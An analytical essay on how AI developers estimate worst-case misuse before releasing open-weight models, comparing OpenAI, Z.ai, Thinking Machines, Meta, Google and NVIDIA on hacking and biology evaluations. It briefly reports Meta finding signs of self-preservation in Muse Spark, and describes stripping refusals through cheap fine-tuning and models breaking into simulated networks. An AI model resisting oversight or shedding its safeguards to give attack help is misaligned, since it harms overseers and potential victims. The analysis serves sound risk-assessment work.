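Two models that score the same at release can score very differently after the same training. GLM-5.3 shows how much training can add. Z.ai built it from the same base model as GLM-5.2 and attributes all of the improvement to later training. By Z.ai's figures, GLM-5.2 scored 24.4% and GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The gain was smaller on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, where the score rose from 77.2% to 84.5%.

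Z.ai calls this ability "emergent" and says it developed faster than the company expected. That surprise is a little hard to believe, since Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had specifically trained the model on cyber exercises. OpenAI's gpt-oss, by contrast, barely improved after training on a few hundred hacking challenges.

Z.ai has its own training system and knows its model well, so an outsider would probably have gained less from the same weights. But anyone who judged a new model against GLM-5.2 in July 2026 would have been using a baseline that more training could raise a long way. This could have made the new model look more dangerous by comparison than it was, or the new model might have had even more room to improve. A developer can't tell which without giving both models the same training.

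### Would someone else have released it?

A developer that expects a rival to release an equally capable model also has to predict when. OpenAI would have been roughly right to expect such a release in 2025, since Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out while it was still testing gpt-oss. The date matters because AISI treats the lag between hosted and open-weight models as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best hosted models to fix weaknesses before everyone has similar tools. Releasing a model four months before its nearest competitor shortens that time by up to four months.

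Short delays may also have some value. In August 2026, Axios reported that Z.ai would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, and would give selected security partners access in the meantime. Z.ai acknowledged that it couldn't control how people changed the model once the weights were released.

Predicting that other developers will release their models can also help cause those releases. If each developer publishes because it expects the others to, all of them publish, and each can say afterwards that its own release made no difference. A developer that waited might find that its competitors waited too. Nobody can be sure of this in advance, but the possibility is a reason to be suspicious of the argument when several developers use it at once.

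### The uneven comparison in the gpt-oss study

OpenAI fine-tuned only gpt-oss for harm, so Wallace and colleagues underestimated how harmful fine-tuning could make the rival models. This probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was.

OpenAI's claim that gpt-oss stayed below High depended on comparisons with human experts and o3, so it isn't affected by the open-weight rivals' lack of the same biology training. OpenAI didn't give o3 that training either, but it used o3 to mark a level of ability it had already rated below High, so how much o3 could have improved with further training doesn't matter.

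The uneven comparison between a modified gpt-oss and unmodified rivals mostly supports the separate claim that gpt-oss barely advanced what open-weight models can do in biology. Suppose the modified gpt-oss scores 60 on a test and an unmodified rival scores 57. An attacker could train the rival too, so its worst case is at least 57. The release then adds at most three points, provided that 60 is the worst case for gpt-oss.

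That condition matters because OpenAI's score for gpt-oss is also a lower bound. When both scores are lower bounds, the true gap can be larger or smaller than the measured one. For example, better training might raise gpt-oss to 70 and the rival only to 62, making the true gap eight points. The comparison is cautious only if OpenAI brought gpt-oss much closer to its maximum than it brought the rivals to theirs. This is likely, given how much more work OpenAI put into gpt-oss, but Wallace and colleagues can't show it without training the rivals.

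The uneven training also can't explain gpt-oss's lead on TroubleshootingBench, because gpt-oss already had that lead at release. OpenAI didn't test the rival open-weight models on cybersecurity, so the case for release in that area depended entirely on the claim that gpt-oss was below the High threshold.

If competing open-weight models were much more dangerous after fine-tuning than OpenAI's tests suggested, gpt-oss added less risk than it seemed to. But people could then already download models closer to the High threshold than OpenAI had measured, so the next release could add less capability before reaching that threshold.

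### How small steps add up

A developer might consider a model too dangerous to release if it scores 60 or more on a test where the best public model scores 50. If four developers then publish models in turn, each three points better than the best one available, each might describe its contribution as marginal, but the fourth model would score 62.

| Release | Best public score before | New score | Increase | Total increase since the start |
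|---|---|---|---|---|
| First developer | 50 | 53 | 3 | 3 |
| Second developer | 53 | 56 | 3 | 6 |
| Third developer | 56 | 59 | 3 | 9 |
| Fourth developer | 59 | 62 | 3 | 12 |

The fourth model exceeds the limit even though no developer made a large increase. All four developers described their own releases accurately. A rule that allowed any increase of up to three points would have permitted all four releases, and it would let a fifth developer reach 65.

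Test noise makes this problem worse. On a test as short as TroubleshootingBench, each developer could honestly report that its model was statistically indistinguishable from the previous one. Even the full 12-point rise from the first model to the last might be hard to detect.

In 2025, Wallace and colleagues advised developers of open-weight models to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk, because a series of releases could otherwise push such models to High or Critical without any obvious jump. They also expected that even small open-weight models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace.

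Open-weight models are especially prone to this escalation because their developers can't withdraw them. Once a downloaded model scores 59, that score stays in the baseline for everyone else permanently.

One could object that the danger doesn't jump at a score of 60. If it grows steadily with the score, the fourth developer does no more harm than the first, and stopping only the fourth seems unfair. The earlier developers have used up most of the increase that the limit allows. If the danger instead rises sharply around 60, perhaps because novices can suddenly finish work they couldn't before, the fourth release is much worse than the others. In both cases, somebody has to track the total increase across releases.

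The simplest way to set a fixed limit is to measure every model against a baseline that doesn't change, like the 2021 baseline in OpenAI's biology threshold. A developer could still weaken such a limit by revising it whenever public models get close, which would in effect be judging marginal risk again.

### Hosted and open-weight models since August 2025

When OpenAI released gpt-oss, its best hosted models were well below High in cybersecurity. They have since reached Critical, a level OpenAI first assigned in September 2026, to GPT-6 Astra.

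Outside tests also show a large jump. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) describes tests on the institute's hardest simulated network, which has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both models broke in on every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. In OpenAI's 2025 tests of gpt-oss, no model could finish even an easy simulated network test without help.

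AISI ran these tests with the models' safeguards switched off. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the network had no staff responding to alerts and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization.

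In its July 2026 analysis, AISI estimated that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best hosted models in cybersecurity, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as hosted models from February. On the simulated networks, it did about as well as a hosted model from the previous November, though AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated what the open-weight models can do, because it made no special effort to bring out their full ability.

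CAISI (2026), the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also judged GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, one of the February models. The security company Irregular placed it in a similar range but found a clear weakness in long operations. In Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the model often completed the early stages of an attack but finished none of the challenges in a test of longer scenarios.

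It isn't clear that the lag is still shrinking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that in October 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated a lag of 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3, then the strongest open-weight model on its cybersecurity index. Epoch and AISI use different tests, so the two figures can't show that the lag has grown either. In general ability, Epoch found an average lag of only four months since January 2026.

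Another comparison suggests a smaller gap in hacking. The evaluation company Vals had models attack two simulated company networks. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, relaying a WIRED story, reports that a DeepSeek open-weight model met 73% of the objectives and a restricted OpenAI model met about 81%. In the harder scenario, which required moving from one company's network into another's, the OpenAI model met 27 of 31 objectives and the DeepSeek model met 21.

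For a release decision, how capable open-weight models are matters more than how far they trail the best hosted models. A steady six-month lag isn't reassuring if hosted models improve enormously in six months. If the lag stayed at six or seven months, an open-weight model as good at hacking as GPT-6 Astra would appear in the spring of 2027. AISI cautions that its July result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jumps that hosted models have made since April 2026.

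### The strongest open-weight models

Open-weight models improved quickly even over the summer of 2026. In a joint assessment (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026), GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench, and Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a month later, scored 32%. If Z.ai's figure of 54.4% for GLM-5.3 is right, the best open-weight score more than doubled between June and August. These increases are much larger than the ones in the imaginary example.

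The joint assessment also tested Kimi K3 on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network. AISI thinks the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't prevent it from trying. The two institutes concluded that it can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone tells it to and gives it initial access. Such systems are less well defended than the targets in OpenAI's definition of High.

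GLM-5.3 comes closer to High on the other criterion, finding and exploiting important vulnerabilities. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, studied the period between a browser's developers publishing a security fix and users receiving it. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six releases of Firefox, at roughly $1,000 each. Z.ai also claims that its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity. On ExploitBench, though, GLM-5.3 still scores well below GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rates High and which scored 76.5% in Z.ai's own comparison. GLM-5.3 could reasonably be placed on either side of the High threshold.

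The evidence in biology is thinner. SaferAI, a safety non-profit, tested GLM-5.2 and found it only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks, so a user wouldn't have needed anti-refusal training to get its help.

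OpenAI was treating ChatGPT Agent as High in biology in July 2025, and GPT-5.5 dates from the spring of 2026. If GLM-5.2 is only a few months behind GPT-5.5, open-weight models may already have passed the level at which OpenAI began treating its models as High. This is a guess based on a second-hand summary, but it is plausible enough that a developer shouldn't assume the public baseline in biology is still below the High threshold.

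### What would a 2025-style comparison permit now?

An American developer might build an open-weight model that, after worst-case training, is about as good at hacking as GLM-5.3. Repeating OpenAI's comparison with other open-weight models would then favour release, because GLM-5.3 is already public.

Comparing the new model with o3 no longer helps, because the new model would be far better than o3, and matching GPT-5.6 Sol would be evidence that the new model is High. The developer would have to show directly that its model was below the High threshold, which would be difficult if the model could produce browser exploits for $1,000.

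A developer that considered only marginal risk would publish the model. Every other developer could likewise publish any model no more dangerous than the most dangerous one already released, so the least cautious developer would in effect set the limit for all the others.

If developers applied only the fixed limit, they would have to withhold a model that exceeded it even when people could already download an equally capable one. This would prevent little harm and would have drawbacks. In a July 2026 letter described by CBS News, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models. They argued that defenders need models comparable to those that attackers use.

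But an existing model reduces the benefits of a new release as well as the risks. If attackers can already use GLM-5.3, defenders can too, just as Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 after the July break-in. The new model would mainly help defenders where it was better than GLM-5.3, such as by being cheaper, smaller or more reliable, and those improvements would also help attackers. Some organizations might also prefer an American model to a Chinese one, a benefit that is less obviously useful to attackers.

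The fixed limit matters most for the first model to cross it, because withholding that model could still prevent a lot of harm. Once an equally dangerous model is public, marginal risk deserves more weight, but the developer needs better evidence of it than OpenAI had in 2025. The developer would have to give the existing model the same harmful training as its own and compare what the two cost to run and alter. Wallace and colleagues couldn't train every rival, but training only the strongest one would have taken much less work and tested their claim about marginal risk far better.

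## Which developers have repeated or rejected the practice?

Thinking Machines, an American AI company, repeated part of OpenAI's estimate before it released two open-weight models in July 2026. It trained copies of both to stop refusing harmful requests, but it doesn't describe training any copy to be better at biology or hacking. Meta has published two open-weight models since gpt-oss without describing a worst-case estimate for either. For one, it explained the omission by saying it assumed that attackers wouldn't be experts in building language models.

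### OpenAI's safety classifiers

Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes the gpt-oss-safeguard models as safety classifiers that OpenAI fine-tuned from the gpt-oss weights. They judge whether content breaks a policy that the user supplies.

It matters fairly little whether OpenAI made a new estimate for these classifiers, because attackers could already download gpt-oss itself. The classifiers would add risk only if their extra training had given them dangerous capabilities that gpt-oss lacked, and training a model to recognize harmful text is unlikely to give it laboratory or hacking skills. Even if a new estimate put gpt-oss above the High threshold, withholding a classifier built from it would do almost nothing to reduce the risk.

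The 2025 result would be very poor evidence about an open-weight model that OpenAI built from newer weights. The company's best hosted models have now reached Critical in cybersecurity, and a smaller model trained to imitate one of them could be far more capable than gpt-oss.

### Inkling without its refusals

Thinking Machines released Inkling on 15 July 2026 and Inkling-Small on 30 July, under a licence that lets anyone modify them. The company also runs Tinker, a service for fine-tuning models, so it expects customers to change the weights.

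Thinking Machines says in its *Inkling Model Card* (2026) that it tested "refusal-suppressed variants" to estimate what the model could do with its safeguards removed. It concludes that the model gives attackers no material help beyond what open-weight models already offer. The *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) uses the same wording and reaches the same conclusion about Inkling-Small.

In its longer post on open weights, Thinking Machines says it fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests, then ran them on its own tests of hacking and of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge. It reports that the altered versions provided no new help on these tasks and remained comparable to existing open-weight models. The company credits OpenAI for the framework and calls the exercise a study "to elicit worst-case capabilities".

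By OpenAI's standard, this is only the easiest of the three builds, without any further training in biology or hacking.

The missing training may not matter much in biology. Wallace and colleagues attributed most of their biology version's gains to the anti-refusal training and the browser, so an Inkling with web access and no refusals might come close to its worst case. Thinking Machines doesn't say whether the altered versions could browse. The released Inkling browses well, scoring 77.1% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, so leaving out the browser could have lowered the scores considerably.

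The gap is more worrying in cybersecurity. Training on hacking tasks barely improved gpt-oss, which Wallace and colleagues attributed largely to the model's difficulty with long computer tasks. Inkling handles such tasks better. It solves 77.6% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, against 62.4% for gpt-oss, though the comparison is rough because the two companies ran the test separately. A model that can already manage long tasks may gain much more from hacking training, as Z.ai's GLM-5.3 seems to have done.

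Data filtering could widen the gap in biology too. Thinking Machines filters training data partly "to advance safety or other objectives", according to its model cards, but it doesn't say what it removed. If it removed documents about dangerous biology, anti-refusal training wouldn't put them back, but an attacker might. In its post, the company says it hopes developers can withhold such knowledge without harming a model's general ability, and calls this an open research question.

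### What Thinking Machines left unpublished

The company published its conclusions about dangerous capabilities without the scores behind them. It doesn't give the budget or skills of its assumed attacker, the method it used to remove refusals, the names of most of its tests, or the result that would have stopped the release. It also doesn't name the open-weight models it compared with the altered versions.

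The refusal rate after fine-tuning is an especially important omission. OpenAI reported that anti-refusal training brought gpt-oss's refusals close to zero, and checked that the model kept its general ability. Without similar figures for Inkling, readers can't rule out that the fine-tuned versions still refused many questions, or that the training reduced their general ability. Either problem would make the models look safer than they are.

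"Comparable" is also hard to interpret without numbers. The altered Inkling could have scored a point below the best rival or five points above it. OpenAI's "near" was vague too, but readers could check it against published results.

The model cards include scores for refusals. On StrongREJECT, a test of how models handle harmful requests, Inkling scores 98.6% and Inkling-Small 98.4%. On the adversarial part of FORTRESS, a similar test, they score 78.0% and 71.6%. Thinking Machines says that refusals aren't a durable safeguard for an open-weight model. An attacker can easily remove them, and the company has published no results for the abilities that would remain.

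Four outside organizations tested Inkling before its release. Of the four, FAR.AI looked for dangerous abilities in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects. Thinking Machines reports that the testers found nothing that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond what existing open-weight models allow. The company doesn't say whether FAR.AI received the altered versions, as SecureBio did with gpt-oss.

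Thinking Machines describes its post as a high-level framework and plans to publish a fuller one that includes evaluations and conditions for stopping a release. The thresholds missing from the post would fit naturally there.

### "Important but not sufficient"

Thinking Machines judged Inkling by marginal risk. It writes that a finding that a model doesn't advance the frontier of dangerous capability is "important but not sufficient". Besides test scores, it considered whether Inkling's handling of images and audio, capacity for customization or accessibility could make harmful abilities meaningfully easier to use. OpenAI's comparison for gpt-oss had used only test scores.

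These questions improve the comparison with existing models, but they don't add a fixed limit, so a series of small increases could still pass. Thinking Machines expects the balance of considerations to change as its models approach the frontier, but it doesn't say what level of ability would make it withhold the weights.

Accessibility raises a harder question for Inkling-Small than for Inkling. Inkling-Small has 276 billion parameters, compared with Inkling's 975 billion, but does better on several tests, including SWE-bench Verified, where it scores 80.2%. A compressed version runs on one Nvidia B300 chip, while the larger model needs four. Even without a record score, Inkling-Small could have added real risk if no similar model had been available at that size.

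But similar models were available. The company's own table includes DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight model with 284 billion parameters, which matches Inkling-Small on a general index of ability and scores only 1.2 points lower on SWE-bench Verified. Inkling's ability to read images, which could help someone show it a failed experiment, wasn't new either. Kimi K2.6 scored 79.0% on a difficult test of reasoning about images, against Inkling's 73.5%.

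The best argument for releasing Inkling is that Z.ai had already published GLM-5.2 in June. GLM-5.2 beat Inkling on every reasoning and agent test for which Thinking Machines reports both scores, and it refused none of SaferAI's hacking or biology tasks, so an attacker would have had little reason to prefer Inkling. It is therefore quite plausible that Inkling added little risk, but the evidence comes mostly from public tests of general ability, because the fine-tuning study is described in too little detail to add much.

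### Meta's Code World Model

Meta released the weights of Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter model for writing and reasoning about code, less than two months after gpt-oss. It based the decision on *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (Song, Ney and colleagues, 2025), which found no frontier risks beyond those already present in the AI ecosystem.

The May 2026 edition of *Code World Model Preparedness Report* says Meta left out malicious fine-tuning because it assumed that "a potential malicious user is not an expert in large language model development". Meta applied this assumption to both parts of the practice, removing refusals and adding harmful abilities. But it called fine-tuning a valuable direction, cited OpenAI's work, and said it planned to include such tests in future evaluations.

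Meta instead compared the model as released with three open-weight models that were already available. The table shows the main results. Higher percentage scores indicate a more capable model.

| Test | Code World Model | gpt-oss | Qwen3-Coder | Llama 4 Maverick | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, cybersecurity questions | 63.6% | 61.4% | 69.0% | 70.5% | None reported |
| Cybench, solved within 10 attempts | 25.0% | 27.5% | 25.0% | 17.5% | None reported |
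| Hack The Box, average steps completed | 41.0% | 41.9% | 53.7% | 54.2% | None reported |
| Meta's private exploitation challenges | 1 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 1 of 12 | None reported |
| Virology Capabilities Test, text only | 23.8% | 40.7% | 25.7% | 27.3% | 22.0% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 31.2% | 48.1% | 33.2% | 39.4% | 31.0% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 32.7% | 47.4% | 38.5% | 41.8% | 33.0% |
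| BioLP-Bench, finding errors in protocols | 17.7% | 25.0% | 12.5% | 15.9% | None reported |
| Meta's protocol test, using safer organisms | 43.6% | 50.3% | 51.0% | 46.0% | None reported |

Code World Model never had the highest score. None of the four models took full control of any of the ten machines that Meta used from Hack The Box, which provides machines for people to practice breaking into. Meta told the models what kinds of flaws the machines contained and, when a model failed a step, gave it the answer so that it could attempt the next one. Meta concluded that Code World Model was within the "moderate" risk level of its safety framework and was unlikely to add meaningfully to existing risks.

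Meta's comparison was more even than OpenAI's in one respect, because all four models in the hacking tests had the same two tools, ten attempts at each challenge and 15 minutes per attempt. Meta acknowledges that testing with such simple tools may understate what the models can do, but this distorts the comparison less than a limitation that affects only the rival models.

The results also show a drawback of judging new models against those already released, since each release can raise the baseline. The released gpt-oss beat the human experts on all three SecureBio tests and led the other models on most of the biology tests, by more than 13 points in virology. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's claim that gpt-oss barely advanced the biology capabilities of open-weight models, because OpenAI compared it with different models. But once gpt-oss was public, it became part of the evidence that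 Code World Model was safe to release. Without gpt-oss in the comparison, Code World Model would have had the highest score on BioLP-Bench and tied for the highest on Cybench.

### Does the attacker need to be an expert?

Meta's reason for leaving out fine-tuning doesn't hold for an open-weight model. One expert can retrain the model and publish the result for people who lack the skill to do it themselves, so the risk depends on whether any expert would do this.

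The assumption also fits badly with the dangers Meta set out to assess. One of the two biological scenarios in its framework concerns highly skilled people gaining access to high-impact weapons. A group capable of attempting such a weapon could probably recruit someone who knew how to fine-tune a language model, even if its biologists didn't. By the time of the May 2026 edition, removing refusals took no expertise, as the Financial Times showed that month with one of Meta's models.

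The decision to release is easier to defend than the reason given for it. Anti-refusal training could have changed most of the biology results only slightly, because the models rarely refused to answer. On WMDP, gpt-oss refused 0.6% of the biology questions and 1.7% of the chemistry questions, and Meta saw no refusals from the other models. On Meta's two private biology tests, gpt-oss refused 3–4% of the questions. Most of the questions were harmless enough that a model had no reason to refuse them.

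An expert attacker would also have had better models to start from. OpenAI had already fine-tuned gpt-oss for harmful uses and judged the result to be below its High capability threshold. Code World Model was generally weaker than gpt-oss at biology and about as good at the hacking challenges, so the same fine-tuning would probably have made it less dangerous than the fine-tuned gpt-oss, or at worst similarly dangerous.

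This defence is weaker for hacking. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* says that models sometimes gave general advice about a challenge instead of attempting the attack, possibly because of their safety training. Meta saw several such answers from gpt-oss in Cybench and thought they might help explain why it solved none of the hard challenges. If Code World Model also did this, its scores understate its hacking ability. Meta accepts that a more comprehensive test of hacking would therefore include malicious fine-tuning.

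Low refusal rates also can't show how much new skill someone could add by retraining the model. Code World Model solved as many Cybench challenges as Qwen3-Coder, which is 15 times as large, with 480 billion parameters. A smaller model is usually cheaper to retrain, so an attacker with a fixed budget could run many more experiments on it. Nobody knows whether those extra experiments would have mattered, and the model's weak results on the practice machines suggest that it would have needed to improve a lot.

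Meta's release was probably safe because better models were already public. That argument would fail the first time Meta released an open-weight model that was better than its rivals, and the assumption about unskilled attackers wouldn't adequately replace it.

### Muse Glimmer's inferred ratings

Muse Glimmer gave Meta a chance to carry out its plan to test fine-tuning. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) dates the release to 10 August 2026. The model has about 30 billion parameters, and its licence allows modification.

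Meta made Muse Glimmer 30B by distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one, in this case Muse Spark, the hosted model behind Meta's AI assistant. According to *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), the smaller model spent the first 95% of pre-training learning to match the probabilities that Muse Spark had given to its 256 most likely next tokens. A compressed version runs on a computer with a good gaming graphics card. The Muse Glimmer team says it published the weights partly so that people could fine-tune and extend the model.

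Meta says in its model card that Muse Glimmer falls outside its framework's definition of "Frontier AI" because it is generally less capable than Muse Spark. Meta rated the model's risks anyway, as a precaution, and gave it "moderate or lower" for chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity, and loss of control, which concerns AI systems escaping human oversight. Unsloth, a company that repackages open-weight models, reproduces the card with its own version of the weights.

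Only the chemical and biological rating came from tests of Muse Glimmer itself. Meta inferred the other two by reasoning that Muse Spark had received the same ratings and Muse Glimmer was broadly weaker.

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* bases the model's cyber rating mainly on a substantial gap between what Muse Spark can do and what the framework's worst scenarios would require. It also cites the model's strong refusals and monitoring for misuse. Inferring the smaller Muse Glimmer's cyber risk from this rating would be reasonable if Glimmer were hosted, but neither safeguard would stop someone who had downloaded it, so only the ability gap applies to Glimmer.

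Whether that gap is enough depends on how much further training could add. A model weaker than Muse Spark at release could overtake it in a particular field if someone trains it for that field, and nobody outside Meta can train Muse Spark in the same way. Meta would have needed either to train Muse Glimmer for hacking or to show that the gap was too wide for training to close.

A model could fall well short of Muse Spark and still be much better at hacking than gpt-oss. Muse Spark solved 65.4% of Cybench on the first attempt, while gpt-oss solved 27.5% in ten attempts in Meta's earlier tests. Muse Glimmer seems much better than gpt-oss at ordinary software work, scoring 76.0% on SWE-bench Verified, so OpenAI's finding that hacking practice hardly helped gpt-oss may not apply to it.

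Meta could have made a better argument from marginal risk. Muse Spark scored 43.5% on CyberGym, far below the 77.2% that Z.ai reports for the open-weight GLM-5.2. If Muse Glimmer is weaker still, an attacker with powerful hardware would do better with GLM-5.2. But many attackers don't have such hardware, and Muse Glimmer is small enough to run at home. For them, the relevant comparison is with other small models, and the model card gives no hacking scores for any.

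The loss-of-control rating has a similar weakness. Meta based Muse Spark's rating partly on how the model tends to behave, and found some signs of self-preservation in controlled tests. A smaller model is probably less able to evade oversight, but it isn't necessarily better behaved, and fine-tuning can change its behaviour.

The October technical report doesn't fill these gaps. According to *Muse Glimmer 30B*, the team "evaluated and mitigated" the model's catastrophic risks, including those from hacking and loss of control, but the report gives no results for these risks. This wording suggests direct testing, whereas the model card says Meta inferred both ratings. Neither document mentions testing a modified version in its account of the risk assessment. The report instead describes safety training built into the weights and a light safety mechanism that runs alongside the model, both of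 which an attacker could remove.

### Muse Glimmer's biology and chemistry scores

Meta couldn't have inferred Muse Glimmer's chemical and biological rating in the same way, because it had judged Muse Spark likely to reach "high risk" before safeguards. Muse Spark's final rating of "moderate or lower" depended on refusals and monitoring, so Meta had to establish that Muse Glimmer was safer without the monitoring.

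The table combines the scores in Muse Glimmer's model card with Meta's earlier results for Muse Spark and gpt-oss. Meta ran the tests at different times, so small differences across the table mean little.

| Test | Muse Glimmer | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6 27B | Kimi K3 | Muse Spark | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 41.5% | 50.6% | 45.9% | 58.9% | 54.4% | 47.4% |
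| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 52.3% | 54.0% | 48.7% | 59.6% | 55.7% | 48.1% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 37.0% | 43.5% | 33.7% | 48.0% | 49.7% | 40.7% |
| WMDP, biology | 86.5% | 85.9% | 84.8% | 89.1% | 88.4% | 86.3% |
| WMDP, chemistry | 75.2% | 80.5% | 74.8% | 84.2% | 85.6% | 73.3% |
| ProtocolQA, multiple choice | 80.2% | 75.8% | 69.1% | 81.9% | 87.3% | No figure given |

Meta concluded that Muse Glimmer was roughly in line with other models of its size and strictly weaker than larger open-weight models. The scores support this, although Meta's comparison included only one larger open-weight model, Kimi K3. Google's Gemma 4 scored higher than Muse Glimmer on four of the six tests. Someone looking for a small open-weight model to misuse in biology would have gained little from the release.

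The ProtocolQA result deserves more discussion than it gets in the model card. Muse Glimmer scored highest among the small models and came within two points of Kimi K3. The test measures troubleshooting, and the modified gpt-oss fell short of human experts because it lacked that skill. An 80% score makes it unlikely that weak troubleshooting is what keeps Muse Glimmer safe. It doesn't show that the model would pass OpenAI's test, because Meta used the easier multiple-choice version.

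Muse Glimmer also scores close to its high-risk teacher, Muse Spark, on some tests. It trails by only 3.4 points on the pathogen test and 1.9 on WMDP's biology questions, but by 12 or 13 points in virology and molecular biology. Meta also ran separate tests on the specific bottlenecks that stop real attackers, and says these too supported a rating of "moderate or lower". Those scores would be more informative than scores on general science questions, but the model card doesn't include them.

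In the scores Meta published for those bottleneck tests, an unnamed open-weight model beat Muse Spark on the biological bottlenecks, 56.3% to 50.0%, and matched it on carrying out an operation, but did worse on chemical threats. Meta's "high risk" judgement also drew on many other tests. Still, if an open-weight model was that close to Muse Spark in April 2026, showing that a new model is no worse than other open-weight models gives little reassurance about absolute risk.

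OpenAI's results can serve as a rough substitute for the estimate Meta didn't make. The released Muse Glimmer is about as capable as the released gpt-oss, scoring higher on three of the five tests with scores for both models and lower on two. OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuned version of gpt-oss stayed below High in biology, so similar training might leave Muse Glimmer below it too. But the margin for gpt-oss was narrow, and Muse Glimmer has at least one advantage for laboratory work, since it can interpret images.

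Meta could have tested this directly at very little cost. Hugging Face found that one H100 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory is enough for LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. Eight are enough to retrain the whole model on example answers. At two dollars per chip-hour, one chip costs about $48 a day and eight cost about $384. Reinforcement learning on the whole model, which is closer to what OpenAI did, usually needs more than eight chips. Even so, a hobbyist could have afforded to train a version of Muse Glimmer not to refuse requests.

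## What have Google, NVIDIA and other American developers tested before releasing weights?

OpenAI and Thinking Machines have described testing deliberately altered copies of their models before releasing the weights. Google, NVIDIA and Reflection AI have since released open-weight models that beat OpenAI's gpt-oss on at least some tests. The evidence doesn't show that any of these three tested an altered copy, and it is unclear whether Google did.

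A developer that tests no altered copy may explain why, as Meta did for Code World Model, or may not mention the subject. It may also consider its model too weak to need the test. A developer's silence is weak evidence that it ran no test. *Guardrails Under Test*, from the Combating Terrorism Center at the American military academy at West Point, points out that developers measure safety privately and are "under no obligation to publish" the results. An executive order of June 2026 also told American agencies to develop a classified process for testing models' hacking abilities, so there may be results that the public will never see.

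### Google's Gemma models

In 2024, Google defended the first Gemma release on the ground that people already had access to larger systems. Without a test, that defence is harder to accept for its newer models, which have scored well on outside tests of relevant biology knowledge. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* describes models of 2.3 to 31 billion parameters. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026), which tried to move hazardous knowledge into removable parts of a model, first measured an unmodified Gemma 4 model at 78.9% on WMDP's biology questions, against 83.2% for a Qwen3.5 model. Meta measured the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 at 85.9%. The two Gemma scores may differ because of model size or the way the questions were asked.

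According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B*, the company published both pre-trained and instruction-tuned weights under a permissive licence. Developers usually teach refusals during instruction tuning, when a model learns to follow requests. A pre-trained model has mostly learned to continue text, so an attacker who starts from one may have few refusals to remove but has to teach it to be a useful assistant. We could therefore learn almost nothing about the pre-trained weights from the instruction-tuned model's refusal rate.

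Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets a standard that the company could apply to an altered Gemma. It defines critical capability levels as the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm through the main routes Google foresees, which include hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These levels concern what a model can do, so the sensible way to apply them to downloadable weights is to test a copy that no longer refuses harmful requests. Google treats the levels as only one part of its decision on whether a risk is acceptable, so a model that reaches one might still be released.

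Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) is a separate safety report on a hosted model. If a hosted model fell well short of a critical level, Google could argue that the smaller, weaker Gemma did too. Meta reasoned this way about Muse Glimmer, and the argument has the same weakness here, because outsiders can retrain only Gemma.

### NVIDIA's Nemotron models

NVIDIA (2026) released Nemotron 3 Ultra, a 550-billion-parameter model, on 4 June 2026. In the model card, NVIDIA calls it "frontier-scale" and describes Nemotron as a family with open training data and recipes as well as open weights. An attacker who knows the original recipe can avoid some of the failed experiments that make retraining expensive. But outside researchers can also search the published data for dangerous biology, which they can't do with gpt-oss.

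NVIDIA uses "frontier" much more narrowly in its safety framework. In *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025) define a frontier model as a general-purpose model that exceeds the abilities of the most advanced existing models. They say NVIDIA was not developing one when the framework took effect in August 2025.

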